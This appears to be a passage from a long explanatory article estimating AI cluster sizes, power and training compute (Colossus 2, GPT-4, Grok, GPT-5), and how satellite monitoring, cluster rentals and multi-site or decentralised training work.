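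Outsiders can also check a cluster's power supply. The data firm Cleanview found that Colossus 2 had no electricity from the utility and ran entirely on gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*, analysts working from aerial images put the site's generating capacity at only 0.4 GW in January. Batteries can cover short peaks, but they can't supply the remaining 0.6 GW of the claimed gigawatt for long. Some news outlets repeated the claim anyway. 24.kg, a news agency in Kyrgyzstan, reported that Musk's company had been the first to pass a gigawatt, but the same article listed the site's power supply as seven 35 MW turbines, which total 245 MW.

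Epoch AI later estimated the site's IT power at 239 MW in mid-January, 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. Even at a high peak PUE of 1.4, which accounts for cooling, the January figure implies only about 330 MW of facility power, well short of the claimed 1 GW. With cooling included, the site probably passed 1 GW between April and June, so Epoch AI's forecast that it would do so in May was about right. IT power alone passed 1 GW only with the expansion that Epoch AI recorded in November.

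However, these later megawatt figures aren't independent of the company, since adding 14% for networking and storage to the running total of cluster sizes in SpaceX's filing gives exactly these three numbers. The dates come largely from satellite images. For June, the cooling and the turbines independently support figures of about 850 MW and 900 MW, respectively.

ITC.ua reports no reply from Musk. It does mention that when someone asked xAI's chatbot Grok about Colossus 2, Grok answered that the launch might be happening in phases. A chatbot's answer isn't a company statement, but it suggests the most charitable reading of the post, that the first phase of a future gigawatt cluster had started up. However, the post's second sentence describes an "upgrade" to 1.5 GW in April, which only makes sense if the site was already at 1 GW.

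SpaceX's own filing is hard to reconcile with Musk's post. The *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, reports a "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 GW on 31 March 2026 for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. This is the number of installed GPUs times the full power draw of each, without cooling and regardless of how much electricity they use. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW, which leaves about 660 MW for Colossus 2, ten weeks after Musk said it had reached a gigawatt. The same filing describes xAI as the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". On these numbers, that was true in March only if the two sites worked as one cluster.

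Outside estimates can also be too high or too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, which was at least two months too early. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk had said by September 25 that 550,000 GPUs were working at Colossus 2, when Epoch AI was still listing about 440,000. Epoch AI did not raise its figure to about 580,000 until November, so Musk may have been right and the outside estimates a few weeks behind.

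### What stays hidden

Satellite images don't reveal who is using the chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has 276,000 H100e. The deal changed nothing that a satellite could photograph, and outsiders know about it because the companies announced it. For Omaha, Epoch AI lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Many deals between AI developers and the cloud companies that host them are secret.

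Ordinary images also don't show whether a site is training a new model or answering customers' questions. They don't show how hard the chips are working either, so all these estimates describe capacity rather than consumption.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they don't reveal the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see the GPUs but considers broad estimates of capacity useful. Analysts have since come very close to the size of Colossus 2's first cluster by counting chillers, but they converted megawatts to chips partly by knowing that xAI buys from Nvidia. Heim and Pilz's objection still applies to companies that use several kinds of chip.

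The Federation's study suggests using images of a building's foundations, taken before the roof goes on, which can show where the rows of racks will stand. It also suggests thermal cameras, which could pick up heat from walls, chillers and substations. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that can do this at 3.5 metres per pixel, went into orbit on 30 March 2026. The study leaves to future research whether the satellite can tell a busy data centre from a half-idle one.

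Some buildings also have cooling that is hard to see from outside. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. This is a significant gap because Amazon owns the second-largest known AI site, and outsiders have to rely more on what the company discloses. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks get hotter. Other owners put water-cooled chillers indoors, but the heat must still be released outside, usually through cooling towers.

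### Monitoring and secrecy

A gigawatt campus is very hard to keep secret, at least in the United States, because the owner needs land, a substation or a power plant, rows of cooling equipment and public permits. The Federation's study recommends satellite images as one way to verify future international agreements on AI, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses such images for nuclear safeguards.

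For AI, satellite images would work best for checking sites that a government or company has already declared. An inspector could confirm that a declared 200 MW data centre has roughly the right amount of cooling, or that construction has stopped. Images alone could not verify a limit on the size of training runs, because they don't show what the chips are computing. A cap on a site's power would need a wide margin, because at the accuracy Epoch AI reports, a site that appears to be at 1 GW could easily have 0.7 GW or 1.4 GW.

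A developer who wanted to avoid attention would do better with several smaller sites in existing buildings, in a country that doesn't publish permits. The Federation's study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can fit inside ordinary commercial or industrial buildings without distinctive equipment. Whether several small sites could together replace one large cluster depends on the network between them.

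Observers also get less warning when a cluster goes into an existing building. A data centre normally takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, which gives them plenty of time to notice it. Colossus 1 went into a former Electrolux factory, where the first sign of construction in Epoch AI's record is a new road on 24 April 2024. By 2 September the site had 100,000 H100e. SpaceX claims an even shorter time, 91 days, for the first cluster of Colossus 2. But the images show land clearing from 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI dates the start of operation to around 19 October, nearly eight months later. SpaceX may have started counting when the first racks arrived, which had happened by July, judging by one of Musk's posts.

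Outside monitoring has so far had its clearest effect on power equipment. Aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where xAI had permission for 15. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

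## How large a model can a cluster of a given size train?

People measure a model's size either by its number of weights or by its training compute, the total FLOP in the run that produced it. Training compute is easier to relate to a cluster, because it is the cluster's speed multiplied by time:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × run length in seconds

Outsiders can often estimate the first two terms from power and chip types. They usually have to guess the other two.

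### Checking the formula

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggests that the company used about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100, the H100's predecessor, peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 25,000 of them reach 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At full speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would have done 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a third of peak, they would have done 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days or 2.2 × 10²⁵ in 100 days.

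Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it also worked from the hardware and the duration, so the agreement is weak evidence. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a better test because Meta published much more about it. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one): two to predict the next token and four to work out how the weight should change. Meta trained Llama's 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

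Meta used 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would take 79 days to do that much arithmetic. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 80 days for 16,000 chips. About 35% utilisation is therefore a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, at least at that size.

### A hundred thousand chips, or a million

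A cluster of 100,000 H100e running for 90 days at 35% utilization performs 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 26 times GPT-4's training compute. A million H100e would perform 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the same conditions. The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as potential systemic risks, a threshold the 100,000 H100e cluster would pass in 40 hours.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time for the 100,000 H100e cluster:

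| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, 35% utilisation, 90 days | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit arithmetic on H100 or Blackwell chips | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit arithmetic on Rubin chips | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% utilisation | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilisation | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 180 days | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

Precision matters because H100e measures 8-bit speed, so a run that uses 16-bit arithmetic is slower than the H100e figure suggests. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data from memory or from each other, or when a fault stops the run. Run length makes the biggest difference, and it is mostly the developer's choice. With 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, 25% utilisation and 30 days, the cluster would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation and 180 days, it would do 1.5 × 10²⁷, or 24 times as much. An outsider who knows the exact number of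 chips therefore still knows little about the size of the run.

### From FLOP to weights

Training compute also limits the number of weights, because a bigger model needs more text to train well. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments in 2022 led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight. At six FLOP per weight per token, training a model with N weights takes 120 × N² FLOP. The 100,000 H100e cluster could train a model with about 2.1 trillion weights in 90 days, using 42 trillion tokens. A cluster ten times as large could train a model with only 6.7 trillion weights in the same time, because the compute needed grows with the square of the number of weights.

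Most large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the weights are used for each token. Only these active weights count in the formula, so a model's total can be several times larger. Outsiders who discuss these numbers on internet forums think that leading American models have about eight total weights for each active one, and that some Chinese models have 20 or 30. They also assume that mixture-of-experts models are trained on about 120 tokens per active weight rather than 20, so the same compute trains fewer active weights.

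Memory is much less of a constraint on training. Ten trillion weights at one byte each take up 10 terabytes, and 100,000 H100s have 8,000 terabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than storing the weights, but still only a small part of the cluster's total.

### How long a run can last

A developer with too few chips can run them for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But it calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

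The argument is about what a developer loses by starting early. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. An earlier start gives it more computing time but ties the run to older methods and older chips. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make computing three times as effective every year and that better chips provide 1.35 times as much of it per dollar, which together makes 4.05-fold. The value of a run that lasts T years and ends on the fixed date is then proportional to

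T × 4.05⁻ᵀ

This is highest when T is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch's 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, a wide range mostly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved twofold a year, the best length would be about a year, and if they improved sixfold it would be under six months.

If the trend in run length continues, runs will reach the limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If the trend has held so far, the largest runs now take seven to eight months, compared with 90 days in the examples above. A run at the limit would use only about three times as much compute as those examples, or 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100e and 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP on a million. To increase compute further, a developer would need more chips for each run, either in one bigger cluster or at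 several sites.

The calculation treats progress as smooth and assumes that a run can't use improvements that arrive after it starts. The second assumption isn't entirely true, since developers can add new chips partway through. Epoch AI accepts this objection for growing budgets and left them out of the main calculation, but it kept hardware progress in because money spent on chips today can't buy better ones later.

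### Estimates for named models

Epoch AI has published estimates for individual models, with a label for its confidence in each.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | reported chips and duration | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | weights and training text | high precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | weights and training text | high precision, preliminary |
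| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | benchmark scores | low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | comparison with other models | speculative |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | chips, duration, company statements | high precision |

The weakest method infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute was known, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range went up to a factor of five. The Opus 4 figure has even less support, because it relies on a guess that the model was larger than an earlier Claude whose compute was itself estimated from benchmarks.

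Grok 3's figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is easier to check. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need 77 days to do that much computation in 8-bit arithmetic, or 154 days in 16-bit. Colossus 1 had that many chips from early September 2024, and xAI released the model in February 2025, about five and a half months later. An 8-bit run would fit easily in that time, but a 16-bit run would barely fit unless xAI also used some of the chips it was adding to the site that winter.

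In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 3, the record grew about fivefold a year, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of the longer trend. The record has hardly grown since, partly because companies now disclose less about their runs, and partly because at least one company, OpenAI, decided to make a run smaller.

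### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

Each whole-number GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. A GPT-5 that continued the pattern would have needed at least 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000 of them. This is consistent with the formula, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 200,000 H100s running for 90 days. But OpenAI also needed its chips for ChatGPT's users and for experiments, and You said that tying up about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible."

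OpenAI had also found a way to improve its models with less additional compute. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text. Post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, then shapes how the model answers and solves problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At that 100-to-1 ratio, tripling post-training compute adds only about 2% to the total.

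Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. With the old methods, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. The smaller final run didn't mean GPT-5 was cheaper to develop. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

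GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but how much less is unclear. The table's figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Epoch AI later guessed that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. That suggests GPT-4.5 used a few times 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that within about a year, tripling it would take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole training compute budget. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but doesn't publish their training compute, so the prediction is hard to test.

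### The models of 2026

The public estimates for 2026's models are much weaker. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on the leading companies' models after early 2025 are limited. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as the company's largest model, but "largest" may refer to the number of weights rather than training compute.

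Most of the newer figures come from forum discussions that estimate what a developer could have done with its chips. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that two late-2025 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were probably the right size for clusters of 100,000 H100s, with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. The formula gives almost the same range for a 90-day run on that cluster, from 13 times GPT-4's compute in 16-bit arithmetic to 26 times in 8-bit.

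Forum estimates of the training compute for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Each company had one to two gigawatts of computing in late 2025. The estimates assume the developer could spare 300 MW of this for one run, which is about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and use them for three months at 40% utilisation.

None of this is evidence about the run itself. The developer could have used half as many chips, or run them for twice as long. You said in late 2025 that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Still, the forum figure is at least feasible. Two hundred thousand H100s were about 40% of OpenAI's chips at the start of 2025, but only about 12% of its computing capacity by the end of the year. So an estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest 2026 models is plausible, but it could easily be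 off by a factor of two or three either way.

### Why a run rarely uses the whole cluster

If all of Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100e worked on one run at 35% utilisation, they could repeat Grok 4's training in under six days and GPT-4's in under six hours. In 90 days they could do about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 16 times the largest known run. No developer is known to have used a whole site of that size for one run.

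Meta is the clearest example of a developer training a model with much less compute than its cluster could supply. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train its most advanced models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 of those chips, according to Epoch AI. Meta never released the model. Behemoth's training used 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of what the full cluster could have performed in 90 days.

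The rest of the chips at a site usually run experiments, inference and reinforcement learning. Developers experiment before a big run because a mistake in the method could waste months of the whole cluster's time. Reinforcement learning needs chips to generate many attempts at a task and then score them.

To see how much computing the developers have for all of this, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five of them were using in December 2025:

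| Developer | H100e, best estimate | 90% range (millions) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 | its own figures for power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 | a share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 | a share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 | statements about Colossus |

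These are totals across all sites, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity. OpenAI's figure is one of the better supported. The company disclosed capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the gigawatts into chips using NVIDIA's sales mix, then made a second estimate of 1.64 million H100e from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud computing bill.

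Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. The Google and Meta figures depend on how much of each company's computing goes to AI research and chatbots rather than to advertising, recommendations or cloud customers. Epoch AI assumes that about half does in each case and acknowledges that this is partly guesswork.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. The R&D share was higher in 2024, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern continued, less than a quarter of OpenAI's capacity was training its released models at the end of 2025. That is at most 435,000 H100e, enough for 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if every chip worked on the same model.

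Anthropic spends a larger share on research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which at most 27% went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to training runs. Customers wanted more than it could serve, so the serving share might have been higher with more chips.

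The totals have grown a lot since December 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Renting out Colossus

A cluster's owner may not be the one training models on it. xAI built both Colossus sites for its own Grok models, and until May 2026 Epoch AI assumed that xAI used all of their capacity. That month, SpaceX made a deal with Anthropic, one of Grok's main competitors, that covered all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

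Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's share-sale filing. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In the same passage, SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, so the site was serving both SpaceX's own training run and Anthropic.

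The deal then grew into several agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars* (2026), which cites Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can cancel before January or March 2027, depending on the agreement. After that, either can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the total could be lower.

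A notice period of ninety days is about as long as GPT-4's training run. A tenant that started an eight-month run after March 2027 couldn't be sure of keeping the chips until it finished. Tenants with short notice periods may prefer to use rented chips for inference or experiments, which are easier to move, though Anthropic hasn't said how it divides its work between sites.

Other tenants have followed. Google is paying $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, and the start-up Reflection AI has a smaller deal at $150 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that Google's GPUs are Blackwell chips, which would make them about 280,000 H100e. Google would then be paying roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's long-term cloud contracts in 2025. Large, ready-to-use clusters have evidently become scarce.

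SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter was $7.6 billion, and more of it came from renting out computing than from the company's own models, according to Sriram (2026) in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). That is about $5 billion for the quarter, more than the $3.75 billion due under the original terms.

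SpaceX hasn't said how much capacity it keeps for Grok, but its tenants' rents allow a rough guess. From December the three tenants will pay about $4.2 billion a month. At Google's price, that would cover 1.26 million of the 1.75 million H100e at the two Colossus sites and leave SpaceX just under 500,000. It would keep more if Anthropic is paying a higher price, or if new chips arrive before the last of the rented capacity does. With 500,000 H100e, SpaceX could do 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about five times Grok 4's training compute.

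## Must the chips for one training run stand in one place?

Most large developers have chips at several sites. Anthropic, for example, uses chips in Indiana and rents more in Memphis. Developers can train one model across two sites, as Google has done since its first Gemini model in 2023. How well this works depends on how much data the sites have to exchange in each training step and how fast the link between them is.

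### What the chips send each other

During training, chips exchange activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next while the model processes text. Gradients are numbers that give the direction in which each weight should change.

Developers usually split the work in three ways at once. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, so activations pass between chips only where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups exchange gradients once per step.

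Engineers call links within a rack scale-up, links between racks scale-out and, more recently, links between sites scale-across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. In an NVL72 rack, each GPU can send about 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbps) to the others, while Microsoft's Fairwater sites give each GPU 800 Gbps between racks. Companies rarely publish the capacity of their scale-across links. One exception is a 52-mile link between two data centres of the cloud company WhiteFiber. DriveNets (2026), which supplied the network, reports a capacity of 111.2 terabits per second (Tbps) and a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. If 50,000 GPUs at each end shared that link, each would get about 2 Gbps, or 0.3% of a Fairwater GPU's bandwidth between racks.

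Delay rules out tensor parallelism between distant sites. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a signal between them takes at least 5.6 milliseconds. If an 80-layer model combined partial results across that distance once per layer in both the forward and backward passes, it would spend a total of 0.9 seconds waiting for signals. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) puts the delay inside a data centre at only a few microseconds.

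Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so a few milliseconds of delay hardly matter, and the limit is the link's bandwidth. Pipeline parallelism is more sensitive to distance than data parallelism but less so than tensor parallelism. It tolerates distance better as models grow, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the activations sent between stages but quadruples the computation (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025).

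### One model on two campuses

Suppose 100,000 H100e are split evenly between two campuses, joined by a link like WhiteFiber's, to train a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth. That model has 2 trillion weights, of which 288 billion are active for each token.

The length of a step depends on the batch, the amount of text that the whole cluster processes between updates. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, a batch of that size takes 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the two campuses can do in 1.6 seconds at 35% utilisation.

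Each campus then sends its gradients to the other. Two trillion numbers of 16 bits each are 32 terabits, which take 0.29 seconds at 111.2 Tbps. If the chips sat idle during the exchange, every step would be 18% longer and a 90-day run would take 106 days. The real penalty would be smaller, because a site can start sending some gradients before it has finished computing the rest. (All this assumes that the link carries 111.2 Tbps in each direction. If that is the total for both, the exchange takes twice as long.)

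Over an ordinary 10 Gbps business internet connection, the same exchange would take 53 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the computation. Conventional data parallelism therefore works between sites only with dedicated fibre.

*GeoTrain* (2026) simulated three sites and found the same dependence on bandwidth. The planning software put the whole job on one site when the links were slow and spread it over several as bandwidth rose.

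The largest worked example is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025. It describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity and connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds per step. The gradients total 1.15 petabits. Sending them over a link of 6 petabits per second takes 190 milliseconds, and signal travel time adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of less than 5% of a step.

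A link of 6 petabits per second would have 54 times the capacity of WhiteFiber's. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, including $290 million for laying fibre and the rest for switches. The buildings alone would cost about $90 billion.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the batch size. Beyond a certain point, adding text to a batch barely improves the update, and Epoch AI got its 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from a study of much smaller runs. With DeepSeek's 63 million, each step would last under 0.3 seconds and the exchange would add almost 80% to it. (For a 90-day run in the two-campus example, the same extrapolation would allow batches about seven times as large as DeepSeek's, which would cut the penalty from 18% to under 3%.)

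### Exchanging less data

Sites with a slow link can exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine the total change in each copy and continue from the result. According to Epoch AI, the researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

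Sites can also compress what they send by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the compression used in the last row of the table. The software sends 64 of every 4,096 values, each with 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position. It saves the values it leaves out and adds them to the next update. The table applies these methods to the two campuses above.

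| Exchange | Data sent each way | Computing time between exchanges | Time at 111.2 Tbps | Time at 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 32 terabits | 1.6 seconds | 0.29 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Every 24 steps, 4 bits | 8 terabits | 38 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 8 terabits | 13 minutes | 0.07 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Every 30 steps, largest changes only | 0.44 terabits | 47 seconds | 0.004 seconds | 44 seconds |

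In the last two rows, even a 10 Gbps connection roughly keeps up with the chips, as long as the sites keep computing while the data travels. But nobody has published a run of this size with those settings, so the loss of quality is unknown.

In tests, smaller models have lost little quality when their training was split between separate groups of chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained Google models on eight such groups, which exchanged a 24th of the model at every step. A model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% with conventional training. Compressing updates to 4 bits raised a smaller model's error by 0.09%, while compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

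A real loss might not show up in those benchmark averages, though. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which going from one group to eight lowered quality as much as training with 1.5 times less compute. In the Google experiments, five times as much training text raised a model's average score by only 2.7 points. A 1.5-fold loss of compute would therefore lower the score by around 0.7 points, compared with differences of 0.4 points between conventional runs. A naive extrapolation of the 2025 result gives a sixfold compute penalty for 10,000 groups but only about 15% for two, which favours a few big campuses over many small sites.

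Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of just 2 to 5 Gbps. The company's announcement by Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, says training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper itself calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company would reserve extra bandwidth for a serious conventional run, and nobody had done so for this one.

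The method also limits the disruption from broken chips. In conventional training one broken chip can stop every other chip, but here it stops only its own group. In the paper's simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, training in eight separate groups kept 88% of the cluster's time useful, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could drop faulty chips and carry on. The 27% given for comparison in the announcement is for a conventional run that couldn't. A company might therefore adopt the method even inside one building.

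### Training over the internet

Some groups go further and train on chips that belong to different owners and are connected only by the internet. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, this way on 1.1 trillion tokens. About 20 participants contributed at a time, each with eight B200 GPUs, according to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in one cluster on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The two models had different training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the slow links affected performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Clark calls Covenant-72B a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

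The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

Covenant's participants each need enough memory for the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* argues that this excludes almost everyone, because eight B200s cost about $50 an hour. Macrocosmos instead split the model across participants. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the company trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 single A100 GPUs in five US data centres, at roughly 65% of the speed of a centralised run. TAO Daily covers the cryptocurrency network that hosted the run, so the figure needs some caution.

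In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute of such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs. At those rates, such runs would take five and a half years to catch up with the largest, and Epoch AI doubts that they will have enough chips to do so this decade.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that runs spread over many places would be harder for governments to detect and shut down. So far, a developer who relied on small sites and ordinary connections would end up far behind the frontier. Linking a few large campuses would avoid that problem, but satellites can see sites of that size.

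### What companies have done

Google has the longest record of training across multiple sites. It has disclosed that it trained the first Gemini across several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. SemiAnalysis has mapped a group of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska, about 100 km apart, that would suit this kind of training. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several buildings. Epoch AI infers that there were two to four of them, close together, and guesses from the model's likely training compute that they may all have been on the campus at New Albany, Ohio. Google has not confirmed which campuses it used for which model.

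*Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists GPT-4.5 as a model that OpenAI trained at many sites, and Grok 3 as one that xAI trained at a single site. In May 2025, NVIDIA tested multi-site training on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has built the most ambitious network that any company has publicly described. It connects the Fairwater sites to each other and to older supercomputers over dedicated fibre. Microsoft says it added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year, and Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying that the company had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, the Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job."

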